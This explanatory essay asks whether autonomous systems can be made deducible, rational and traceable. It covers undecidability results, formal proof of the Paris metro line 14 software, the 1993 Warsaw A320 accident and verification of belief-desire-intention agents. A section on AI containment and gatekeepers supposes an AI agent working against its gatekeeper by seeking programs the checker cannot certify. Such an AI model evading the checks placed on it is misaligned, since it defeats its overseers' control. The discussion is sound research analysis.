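# Can autonomous systems be built so that their decisions are always rational and traceable?

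## What it means for behaviour to be deducible, rational and traceable

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless metro trains, self-driving cars, aircraft software that steers away from collisions, and programs that use a language model to book travel or edit code. Autonomy comes in degrees. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), a paper on how regulators could approve such machines, describes a robot that plans its own path while a remote controller sets the overall goal.

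Regulators, engineers and the public tend to want an autonomous system's behaviour to be deducible, rational and traceable. Behaviour is deducible if someone can work it out in advance, from the design and stated assumptions, for every input those assumptions permit. A choice is rational if it best serves the system's goals given the information the system has. A decision is traceable if someone can afterwards reconstruct its inputs, internal steps and causes.

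Behaviour can have any one of these three properties without the others. If a robot vacuum cleaner turns left at every obstacle, anyone can deduce what it will do and trace why it did it, but the rule is irrational because the machine may keep circling a table leg. A game-playing program that finds excellent moves by random sampling and keeps no records chooses rationally, but nobody can predict its moves or show afterwards how it found them. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Its decisions are partly traceable, because an engineer can replay the arithmetic from a log of every input, intermediate value and output. But the log contains no reason that a person would recognise, and it doesn't help anyone deduce how the network will respond to new inputs.

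Whether a choice is rational in this sense depends on the information the system has. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, regards a system as rational when it chooses actions that it believes promise success, even if those beliefs are false. A car that brakes hard because its sensors classified a shadow as a child has made a rational choice by this definition, though a bad one. Fisher and colleagues instead use "rational agent" for software structured around goals, beliefs and intentions, which can still choose poorly. The tests of language models described later need stricter, mathematical definitions.

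Tracing a decision also requires a record of the reasons for it, as well as of what happened. Fisher and colleagues compare two speeding cars. The software in one has a wrong belief about the speed limit, while the software in the other has concluded that speeding briefly is the best way to avoid an accident. A log of speeds alone would look the same for both cars, but a regulator would want to treat them very differently.

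### Design transparency

A system has design transparency if people can inspect and understand how engineers built it to make decisions. Much of the debate about design transparency in robotics goes back to principles that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research, published in 2011. The fourth principle forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". Read literally, this requirement is easy to meet. A companion robot meets it if its owner knows that it is a machine, and a technical manual on a website might be enough.

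In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) found several stronger definitions of transparency in use. Some researchers meant that a robot should report how reliable it is in its current situation, and one early experiment found that such feedback helped people judge when to rely on an imperfect system. Others meant that a robot should raise an alert when it behaves unexpectedly, but a malfunctioning robot may also fail to detect the malfunction. Theodorou and colleagues also object that both definitions cover only exceptional circumstances. They want a mechanism that can report the robot's behaviour, reliability, senses and goals at any time, in a form its users can understand.

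Researchers have built a display that flashes each part of a robot's plan as the robot activates it. Observers who watched the display alongside the robot understood what it was doing markedly more accurately than those who saw the robot alone. But the display has to hide detail, because a robot can make thousands of small decisions a minute, and the data that let people inspect a robot also make it worth hacking. In some uses, such as a companion robot for children, knowing how the machine works may make it less effective.

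The experiment measured how well observers understood a robot in front of them. It did not test whether anyone could deduce what the robot would do in a situation nobody had seen, which requires different tools.

### Predicting an output and proving a property

"Working out the behaviour in advance" can mean predicting each output or proving a property that all the outputs share. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a neural network that receives a photograph and produces a number for its confidence that the photograph shows a cat. The number might initially be 1.3 or −0.2, but a final step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. The output is therefore certain to lie between 0 and 1 for any photograph, although finding its exact value still requires doing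 the network's arithmetic.

A third approach is to run the system and see what happens. If the system is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), a run shows the output for that one input only. Small systems can be run on every possible input. A controller with 20 on/off inputs and no memory has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible cases, which a laptop can check in moments. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in a common test set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 levels each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A machine that checked a billion images a second for a billion years would get through roughly 3 × 10²⁵. For inputs of this size, certainty has to come from arguments that cover huge sets of cases at once, as the argument about the clipped number does.

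### Specifications, models and ways of checking

Any such argument needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a barrier at a railway level crossing, the specification might be that the barrier is down whenever a train is on the crossing. The argument also needs an environment model, a mathematical description of the world that the proof assumes. Suppose that trains never exceed 160 km/h, that a sensor detects each one 2 km away, and that the barrier takes 15 seconds to close. A train at full speed needs 45 seconds to cover the 2 km, so the barrier closes in time. If ice blocks the sensor, a car on the crossing is in danger even though the proof is still valid, because the proof assumes that the sensor works. Rakow, whose method depends on a world model fixed at design time, accepts that no such model will match reality. A specification can also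 omit a requirement that matters, as the next section discusses.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. In theorem proving, a person or a program uses rules of logic to derive the specification from a description of the system, usually with software checking every step. This method can cover infinitely many cases, but it often takes a lot of expert labour. In model checking, software automatically explores every state that a finite model can reach, and if it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led there. The main obstacle is the number of states, which can double with every added bit of memory. Testing runs the real system on selected inputs. It needs no model and can reveal faults, but it can establish their absence only in very small systems. In runtime checking, a separate component watches the system as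 it operates and raises an alarm or steps in if it detects a violation.

A verifier is sound if it never passes a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it passes every system that meets the specification. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither is useful. The question is therefore how much of each property a verifier can have at once.

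### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. This question is called the halting problem, and it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short proof along these lines. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If H returns yes, G loops forever, and if H returns no, G stops. When G is given its own text, it therefore stops only if H returned no and loops only if H returned yes. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so H cannot exist.

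In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result with what is now called Rice's theorem: every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof turns any checker for such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose that a program which loops forever on every input lacks the property P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Some other program Q has P. To test whether a machine M halts on an input w, we can build a program R that first runs M on w and then behaves exactly like Q. If M halts on w, R computes what Q computes, so it has P. If M doesn't halt, R loops forever on every input, so it lacks P. A correct checker for P could therefore determine whether M halts on w, which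 Turing proved no program can do for every M and w.

Pérez-Acle's example also shows why design transparency does not guarantee deducible behaviour. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The code is a few lines long, and any programmer can read it. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026.

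### Does undecidability rule out verified AI?

Several authors have concluded that it does, at least for the most capable systems. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues adapt the halting problem. Their program HaltHarm runs an arbitrary machine on an arbitrary input and, if that run finishes, carries out an action that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the machine halts, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem. They then assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, with the state of the world as its input, and infer that no procedure can contain it.

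Recent papers still use this argument. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies Rice's theorem even to ordinary properties, such as whether a customer-service agent stays within its refund limit. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes teaching students that guarantees about "aligned" AI "can never be total". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) calls perfect alignment of agents mathematically unattainable.

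The theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues against Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from settling whether a particular program has a property. For example, a program whose only instruction is to return the number 7 clearly stays within its refund limit. Even Yampolskiy (2020), who is deeply sceptical that people can control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs". An engineer can instead write a program with the proof in mind, and discard it if the proof fails.

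This reply has a gap when a fixed program can run whatever code it receives or writes. Whether an input is harmful is then undecidable, so no procedure can sort all possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones. But it is easy to tell that such a program is not safe on every input, because it can execute anything, including something forbidden. A careful designer would not let it run arbitrary code without safeguards.

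Fox also objects that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply, because containment depends partly on how a machine computes. For example, a machine might leak a secret through its memory without ever printing it. This is correct, but it does little to show that containment is decidable. HaltHarm requires only a forbidden action, not Rice's theorem, and Fox suspects that containment is undecidable anyway.

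The more useful way out is to give up completeness. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. If a program breaks a rule of the form "never do X", watching it run will eventually expose the violation, but no checkable evidence can confirm compliance for every compliant program. The gatekeeper can still be sound, admitting no unsafe programs, if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. Working systems do this. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for loading small extensions into the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the recipient's computer checks.

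Every sound gatekeeper must also reject infinitely many safe programs. One such program, which is easy to construct, searches for a certificate from the gatekeeper that the program is safe, and does X if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never issue that certificate, so the program never does X. It is therefore safe but uncertified, and it is about as long as the gatekeeper's code. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) contains a similar self-referential program that no accurate verifier can certify. Such programs look contrived, and Pérez-Acle has some evidence that they are. Among 2.2 million random short programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and observing each program for 128 steps revealed all the unsafe ones. But random instruction sequences poorly represent the software that an AI agent writes, and an agent working against its gatekeeper would have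 reason to look for the contrived cases.

Another reply is that physical computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle. This is of limited practical help, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states. Pérez-Acle proves that even under a time limit, any checker that is right about every program must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

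Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, takes the argument against verification furthest. He concedes that exhaustive search can settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that no method is sound, complete and fast together, and that no algorithm covers all finite systems at once. A machine that rewrites its own code does not stay one fixed system, and no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. This last result is the strongest part of his case, but it too concerns all programs at once. A designer can still require a checked proof for each new version, and accept that this blocks some harmless improvements. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably calls such restrictions sacrifices of generality.

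The dispute is about whether restricted systems can do the work people want from AI. Alfonseca and colleagues think they can't. They write that formal verification suits train scheduling, but that epidemics, poverty and climate change call for unrestricted programs. They may be right, but this is a forecast about engineering, and nothing in computability theory shows that the useful programs fall outside those whose behaviour can be proved.

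Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result but conclude that designers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to certify finished systems. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. Designers can add a judge, a program that also always halts and that approves or rejects each output, and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. The combined system then meets the judge's criteria on every input, however opaque the network is. Putting the network in a loop, as agent software does, can break this guarantee because the loop may never end and the judge assesses only one output at a time. A hard limit on the number of steps restores halting, but individually approved outputs may still produce a result nobody wanted when combined. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining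 the judge.

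## A proved metro and a landing that went wrong by the rules

Transport engineers have long had trouble defining such a judge, because a driverless train or an airliner's braking system follows rules that somebody wrote in advance. Engineers proved that the safety software on line 14 of the Paris metro followed its rules, and its developers report that nobody has found a bug in it since. When an airliner landed in Warsaw in 1993, its computers also followed their rules, but for nine seconds those rules kept the crew from using equipment they needed to stop the plane.

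### How the B method works

Line 14 of the Paris metro, also called Météor, opened on 15 October 1998. It was the network's first fully automated line, according to *Ligne 14 Heritage* by RATP, the city's public transport operator. The trains have no driver on board, so the software has to keep them apart and trigger the emergency brake. RATP had the safety-critical part of the software written with the B method, in which engineers develop a program and the proof of its correctness together.

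They begin with an abstract machine, a mathematical description with variables, operations that change them, and an invariant. The invariant is a statement about the variables that must always be true. A tool then generates proof obligations, the formulas that someone must prove to show that the invariant always holds.

Take the rule that a train's doors may be open only while the train is stationary at a platform. A small abstract machine for this rule needs three variables: *doors*, which is open or closed, and *stopped* and *docked*, which are true or false. With ⇒ for "implies", the invariant is:

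doors = open ⇒ (stopped and docked)

The machine starts with the doors closed, so the invariant is initially true. One operation handles requests to open the doors. If *stopped* and *docked* are both true, it sets *doors* to open. Otherwise, it changes nothing. The departure operation sets *stopped* and *docked* to false.

Each operation has a proof obligation, which is to show that if the invariant is true before the operation, it is still true afterwards. To see what this requires, we replace the variables in the invariant with their new values. Opening the doors turns the invariant into "open = open ⇒ (stopped and docked)", which reduces to "stopped and docked", a condition the operation has already tested. Departure turns it into "doors = open ⇒ false", which is true only if the doors are closed. If the engineer didn't make departure conditional on closed doors, the obligation can't be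 proved, and the failed attempt shows where the mistake is.

The abstract machine isn't a program yet. A computer on a train has measurements, not a variable that simply records whether the train has docked. In refinement, engineers replace abstract variables with more concrete ones and prove that the new version does nothing the old one ruled out. The concrete variables here could be a speed *v* in centimetres per second, a position *x* in centimetres along the track, and a door command *d* that is 1 for open and 0 for closed. A linking formula connects the two descriptions, with ⇔ for "exactly when":

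stopped ⇔ v = 0
docked ⇔ a ≤ x ≤ b
doors = open ⇔ d = 1

The numbers *a* and *b* mark the ends of the stretch of track where every door faces the platform. The concrete operation now sets d to 1 if v = 0 and a ≤ x ≤ b. Its proof obligation is to show that if the abstract and concrete versions start in matching states, any step of the concrete version ends in a state that matches a possible result of the abstract one. This holds because, by the linking formula, the two tests succeed in exactly the same cases and d = 1 matches open doors. The invariant therefore carries over to the concrete program, where d can be 1 only if v = 0 and a ≤ x ≤ b.

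If a programmer worried about noisy sensors had instead written v ≤ 5, the proof would fail, because at v = 3 the concrete program would open the doors while the abstract machine kept them closed.

Real projects can repeat this step several times. The last version must be in B0, which *Teaching and Training Formalization* (2023) describes as the subset of the B language used for implementations. On line 14, the final models became code in Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

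### The size of the proof and the record in service

Lecomte (2009) reports in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that the line 14 models contained more than 110,000 lines of B, which yielded 86,000 lines of Ada. Once the proofs were complete, engineers found no bugs in functional validation, integration or tests on the line. In 2009 the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0. A follow-up with the same main title, by Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), still records no bugs. The original system has since left service. Its replacement first carried passengers on 26 February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of line 14 in Paris*.

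Lecomte works for ClearSy, which makes the method's main tool, Atelier B, so he has an interest in the method's success. The software may also still contain bugs that nobody has detected. But two decades of driverless service on a busy line is a severe test, and few programs of this size have a comparable record.

Lecomte and colleagues also give figures for the proof work on a typical automatic train pilot from a later project. Its models generated 23,000 proof obligations, and software proved 83 per cent of them automatically. People had to guide the proofs of the other 17 per cent, or about 3,900. To help the prover, engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules, and they had to prove 15 per cent of those (about 450) by hand. A false rule could let the prover accept a false obligation. The project contained roughly 100,000 lines of B and 110,000 lines of ordinary handwritten code for functions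 that were not critical to safety.

A proof is also only as trustworthy as the program that checks it, and Atelier B itself had not been developed using formal methods. According to Lecomte, RATP dealt with this by having outside experts examine the theorem prover. Engineers also built a second prover to validate most of the first one's rules, a committee proved the rest by hand, and a third, very small prover checked the second. At one point, nearly as many people were verifying the process and its documents as were writing the software.

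### What the proofs took for granted

In the door example, the proof covers *v*, the speed in the computer's memory. It doesn't establish that *v* matches the train's actual speed. If the wheels lock and the train slides on a wet rail, a sensor on the axle may read zero. The program would then open the doors while the train was still moving, even though the proof was valid.

Line 14 rested on many assumptions of this kind. The B method applies to sequential code that nothing interrupts, so the proofs did not cover the system's timing or the basic software underneath. They did not cover the hardware either. Lecomte and colleagues say that a formal method is not enough to demonstrate safety, because the safety case must also consider how the machine running the software can fail. Metro software also depends on large tables of data about tracks and signals. In the early 2000s, people checked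 this data by hand, often taking more than six months to compare some 100,000 items with 1,000 rules. Once engineers had written the rules formally, automatic tools cut the checking to minutes.

The proof also assumed that the specification was correct. Someone has to translate requirements from ordinary language into mathematics, and Lecomte reports that two or three lines of technical jargon can become a full page of formulas. No theorem can establish that those formulas express what the original text meant. In another metro, an automatic pilot couldn't stop a train at a platform because of an error in the specification. Engineers also proved a model of a USB device correct, but discovered that it broke the USB protocol only when they animated the model and watched it run. One condition was too strict.

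The door invariant has the same weakness. It forbids doors from opening in the wrong place, so a train whose doors never open satisfies it. Passengers also want the doors to open in the right place, and somebody has to remember to write that down as a separate requirement.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airport. Pilots of earlier flights had warned of windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the crew came in fast, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They planned to land with some wind from ahead and from the side, but by the time the aircraft reached the runway, the wind had swung round behind it.

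An A320 has three main ways to slow down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings, destroy their lift and so press the wheels onto the ground. Reverse thrust redirects the engines' air flow forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. Spoilers or reverse thrust at the wrong moment in flight could cause a crash, so the designers made the computers withhold them until sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives these conditions:

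- Ground spoilers, once selected, extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.
- Reverse thrust, once selected, worked only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
- Wheel brakes worked in their normal mode once the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated. Elsewhere in the document, the investigators give this threshold as 72 knots.

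The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the expected crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first. Investigators used the flight recorder to reconstruct what followed second by second.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main wheels touch down | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 15:33:51 | Nose wheel touches down | 1,028 m | 164 knots |
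| 15:33:52 | Crew sets reverse thrust levers to full | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 15:33:57 | Left shock absorber compresses | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers reach full extension | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 15:34:02 | Engines reach full reverse thrust | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the end of the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | Aircraft hits an embankment | 2,890 m | 58 knots |

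The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first touchdown and, when nothing happened, asked his colleague to help. The brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left shock absorber compressed. In the nine seconds between the two touchdowns, the aircraft used up 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway. The impact killed the pilot in the right-hand seat, and one passenger died in the burning cabin. Another 51 people were seriously injured and five had minor injuries.

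Anyone with the conditions and the sensor readings can work out what the computers would do during those nine seconds. Reverse thrust needed both shock absorbers to be compressed, and only one was, so it stayed off. The spoilers needed either the same compression or fast-turning wheels on both legs, and neither condition was met. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) explains that the tyres were aquaplaning, or skating on a film of water, and didn't spin up. The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable. Its behaviour followed from its design, and investigators could trace it to its causes. Withholding the spoilers was even rational in Rakow's sense, since the readings matched those of an aircraft that had not fully landed.

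The braking devices were supposed to work only on the ground. The computers could not directly measure whether the aircraft was on the ground, so the designers defined this through weight and wheel speed. On most landings the definition is accurate. At Warsaw the aircraft was moving along the runway fast enough for its wings to carry most of its weight, and water kept its wheels from turning properly. Even a correct proof that the software implemented its conditions would not have kept the aircraft from hitting the embankment.

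### How much of the accident was the logic's fault?

The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The cockpit displays showed it, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. The investigators listed the design of the braking logic and gaps in the manual as factors that affected what the crew did. They also noted that the crew could not override the lock on spoilers and reverse thrust in an emergency.

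Leyman, an engineer who had earlier worked with Airbus, modelled the landing to estimate what each factor contributed. He calculates that if one main leg and the nose leg had been enough to trigger braking, as on the larger A330 and A340, and nothing else had changed, the aircraft would have stopped 2,745 metres from the start of the runway, with a margin of only 55 metres. If the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual and landed with the wings level, both shock absorbers would have compressed without the delay and the aircraft would have stopped after 2,225 metres. Leyman concludes that it isn't useful to single out one cause.

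His calculations also show that the logic relied on an assumption about speed. By his estimate, the conditions worked properly up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots for windshear, which left 3 knots to spare in gusty weather. Airbus's manual allowed 15. Flight 2904 was about 29 knots too fast as it came over the runway.

Airbus later changed the rule. The Australian regulator's directive, CASA's *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997), dates the first version of the change to January 1995. The French regulator's directive, DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), made the change compulsory within twelve months. Its stated purpose is to reduce braking delays on landings in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways, and it doesn't mention Warsaw. Airbus' *Safety First* (2010) describes the new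 function, which partly extends the spoilers if one main leg is on the ground and the crew has selected reverse thrust on at least one engine. On the Warsaw timeline, both conditions were true at 15:33:52, five seconds and about 400 metres before the old rule allowed the spoilers to extend.

Every version of the rule has to trade the risk of braking late against the risk of losing lift early. Airbus found that spoilers extending during a bounce were the root cause of 15 to 20 per cent of hard landings, because an aircraft that suddenly loses lift can drop 5 to 15 feet onto the runway. The company then changed the logic again, partly to soften such bounces and partly to let spoilers extend when a pilot had left a lever in the wrong position. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus began work on another change to the spoiler computer after a later accident at Tallinn involving an A320 that was practising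 touch-and-go landings.

### What does a program proof establish?

Long before either case, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was "bound to fail". Mathematicians, they said, come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, use it, generalise it and connect it with other results, not because someone has written out every logical step. Even then errors can last for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and his colleagues thought program proofs were too long and dull for anyone to want to read, so no community would ever test them in this way, and one could only accept them on faith or reject them.

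Line 14 counts heavily against the prediction. People don't need to enjoy reading thousands of small proof obligations if a program can check them. But the checks on Atelier B suggest that De Millo and colleagues were right about the need for outside scrutiny. At RATP this scrutiny went mainly to the prover and its rules, which engineers can reuse on every later project. De Millo and colleagues also objected that real programs keep changing and that their specifications are complex. Change was a minor problem for software that stayed at version 1.0 for a decade, but Lecomte still describes the problem of complex specifications thirty years later.

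Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist known for his work on proofs about concurrent programs, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations, but complained that it offered a choice between reasonable engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect far too much of it. He conceded that there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

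In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made an objection that applies even to flawless proofs. He began with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar was picking up the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. Smith pointed out that a program works on a model of the world, and any model leaves things out. A proof connects the program to the model but doesn't show that the model fits the world, and he thought there was no theory of how models relate to the world. Critics now raise the same objection against plans to prove that advanced AI is safe.

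The Warsaw landing fits this account closely, since the software's model equated landing with compressed shock absorbers or spinning wheels. Smith also foresaw the problem of the missing override. Designers can exclude people from a system so that its behaviour is easier to establish, or include them so that they can correct its mistakes. In Greenland human judgement prevented a disaster. At Warsaw the pilots could not overrule the computers, but their own judgement was also unreliable. They had misjudged the wind, and when the right wheels touched down, they wrongly believed that both main legs were on the runway. Smith put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines, but thirteen years later metro line 14 went into service with 86,000 lines of code.

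The philosopher James Fetzer placed the gap elsewhere in 1988. He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm, as in mathematics, because it is an abstract object, but that no proof can guarantee how a program will run on a machine, because that is a physical process. Many verification researchers replied angrily. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young of the company Computational Logic summarised his argument in a critical letter. Their colleagues were then linking proofs about a compiler, an assembler and a processor design into one chain, which can extend the proof down to the logic of the circuits. Fetzer is still right that the last step, from a circuit diagram to a piece of silicon, can be supported by evidence but not proved, but bridge builders rely on calculations with the same limitation.

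In the Warsaw landing, the program's conditions did not match the runway, and Smith's objection applies to this mismatch. The investigators did not trace the delay to a computer that failed to execute its program. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, generalises the point in a column that egdaylight quotes: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". In her view, formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. *A Case for Specification Validation* (2008) likewise criticises certification standards and research for concentrating almost entirely on verification and neglecting whether the requirements are right.

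Mathematical methods can still help with requirements, because writing a rule formally forces its author to settle what it means. After the accident, Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, rewrote the manual's description of the A320 braking system as formal diagrams and found ambiguities and gaps. Public accounts of the logic also differ. For example, Leyman describes a spoiler condition that requires only one main wheel to be on the ground and turning fast enough, while the official investigators describe one that requires fast-turning wheels on both main landing gear legs.

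Railway engineers have also modelled more than the software. Lecomte describes how RATP wanted to try platform screen doors on line 13 without modifying the trains. Engineers first modelled the doors and their controller together and verified that the system could never create a forbidden connection between the train and either the platform or the tracks. The software models assumed that the sensors worked normally, so a separate safety team estimated how often outside disturbances would mislead the controller, calculated the resulting risk, and compared its estimates with the results of an eight-month trial in three stations. If disturbances had been frequent enough to push the system below its required safety level, RATP would have had to redesign the controllers, even if the proofs were sound.

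## Agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and plans

The metro software and the A320's braking logic had rules but no goals of their own. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher illustrate the difference with a walking robot. If it takes shorter steps on ice, it is only adapting to the ground, but they would call it autonomous if it could also turn aside to examine something interesting.

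Engineers can record why an autonomous system chose an action by writing the reasons into its program. The best-known design of this kind is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. An agent here is a program that makes its own decisions. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. A programmer also gives it a library of plans for reaching those goals. These terms don't imply that the program has a mind, since a belief is just an entry in a list that it can look up.

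### A small decision-maker above a control system

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) use a BDI agent only for high-level decisions. An ordinary control system below it uses continuous measurements to steer, hold speed or fire thrusters. An abstraction engine translates between the two. For example, it turns a series of fuel pressure readings into the belief that a thruster is broken. It also turns the agent's commands into instructions for the controller.

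Splitting the system into one part that makes decisions and another that controls motion lets engineers analyse the decisions with logic and the motion with calculus. They could instead describe the whole machine as a hybrid automaton, a model that combines separate operating modes with equations for motion within each mode. But these models become unwieldy when decisions are complicated, and it is hard to work out from them why the machine did something.

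### From percept to action

In Dennis and colleagues' simplest example, a robot searches a collapsed building for a buried person. The building is a three-by-three grid of squares, and the robot detects the person only when both are in the same square. The robot's goal is to be able to leave, which requires it to believe that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The guard lists conditions on the agent's beliefs, and the body lists the steps to carry out if they are true. Here are two of the robot's plans in simplified notation, where S and T are squares:

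```
leave:  at(S), not human(S), not area_empty, unchecked(T)
        → add empty(S); remove at(S); add at(T); move_to(T)

leave:  at(S), human(S)
        → add found
```

Suppose the robot is at square (0,1) and the person is at (0,2). The sensor detects nobody, so the robot has no belief *human(0,1)* and the guard of the first plan is true. The robot records (0,1) as empty, changes its recorded position to (0,2) and tells the motors to go there. Now the sensor detects the person, and the program adds the belief *human(0,2)*. That makes the second guard true, so the robot adds the belief *found*. This belief triggers another plan, which sends the location to a second robot that can lift rubble. Anyone with a log of the beliefs and plans can reconstruct the decision.

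The notation also shows where the robot could go wrong. The condition *not human(S)* is true whenever the belief is missing, so a dead sensor has the same effect as an empty square. The robot records its arrival at T just before the motors start, and no sensor confirms that it gets there.

### Running the program on every input

Dennis and colleagues checked their agents with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for BDI programs. AJPF runs the program in a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. It therefore checks the code that will make the decisions, not a separate model that might contain mistakes.

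This check runs without the physical sensors, so a small Java program supplies percepts, the true-or-false reports that normally come from them. It picks them at random, and AJPF follows every option at each random choice. Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* gives an example with two plans, one to stop if there is an obstacle and one to follow a path if there is a path. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the robot behaves correctly in three of the four combinations of percepts but keeps going when it detects both a path and an obstacle. Dennis says AJPF typically finds errors of this kind, in which several things happen at once and the programmer has not specified the priorities correctly.

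This environment model makes few assumptions about the world. It even includes sensor reports that a driver is braking and accelerating at the same time, which a faulty sensor might produce. But it assumes that the agent reasons instantaneously and that percepts change only when the agent acts, so the satellite proofs described below do not cover a thruster that fails halfway through a chain of reasoning.

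### Proving what an agent believes

AJPF's property language adds symbols for an agent's mental bookkeeping to ordinary temporal logic. □ means "at all future moments" and ◇ means "at some future moment". B, G, I and A stand for what the agent believes, has as a goal, intends and does. A conventional safety proof would aim to show

□¬bad

or "nothing bad ever happens". Dennis and colleagues replace this with

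□B¬bad

which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Read strictly, the formula is a little stronger, because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no opinion would satisfy the English sentence but not the formula. Similarly, they replace ◇good, the claim that something good eventually happens, with ◇B good.

The change makes the proof much easier, because a program has a finite set of beliefs to check, while the physical world has endless possible states. But an agent that ignored its sensors could also go through life without ever believing that anything bad had happened. More useful properties link beliefs to actions or to other beliefs. For the search robot, AJPF proved that:

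- if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty;
- if it never believes it sees a person, it will eventually have believed itself to be in each of the nine squares.

A robot with a dead sensor satisfies both properties but still misses the person under the rubble. It visits all nine squares, records each as empty, concludes that it may leave, and does so.

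To prove that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions. The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the person stays still. An automatic theorem prover then uses these assumptions and the second property to prove that the robot eventually finds the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other.

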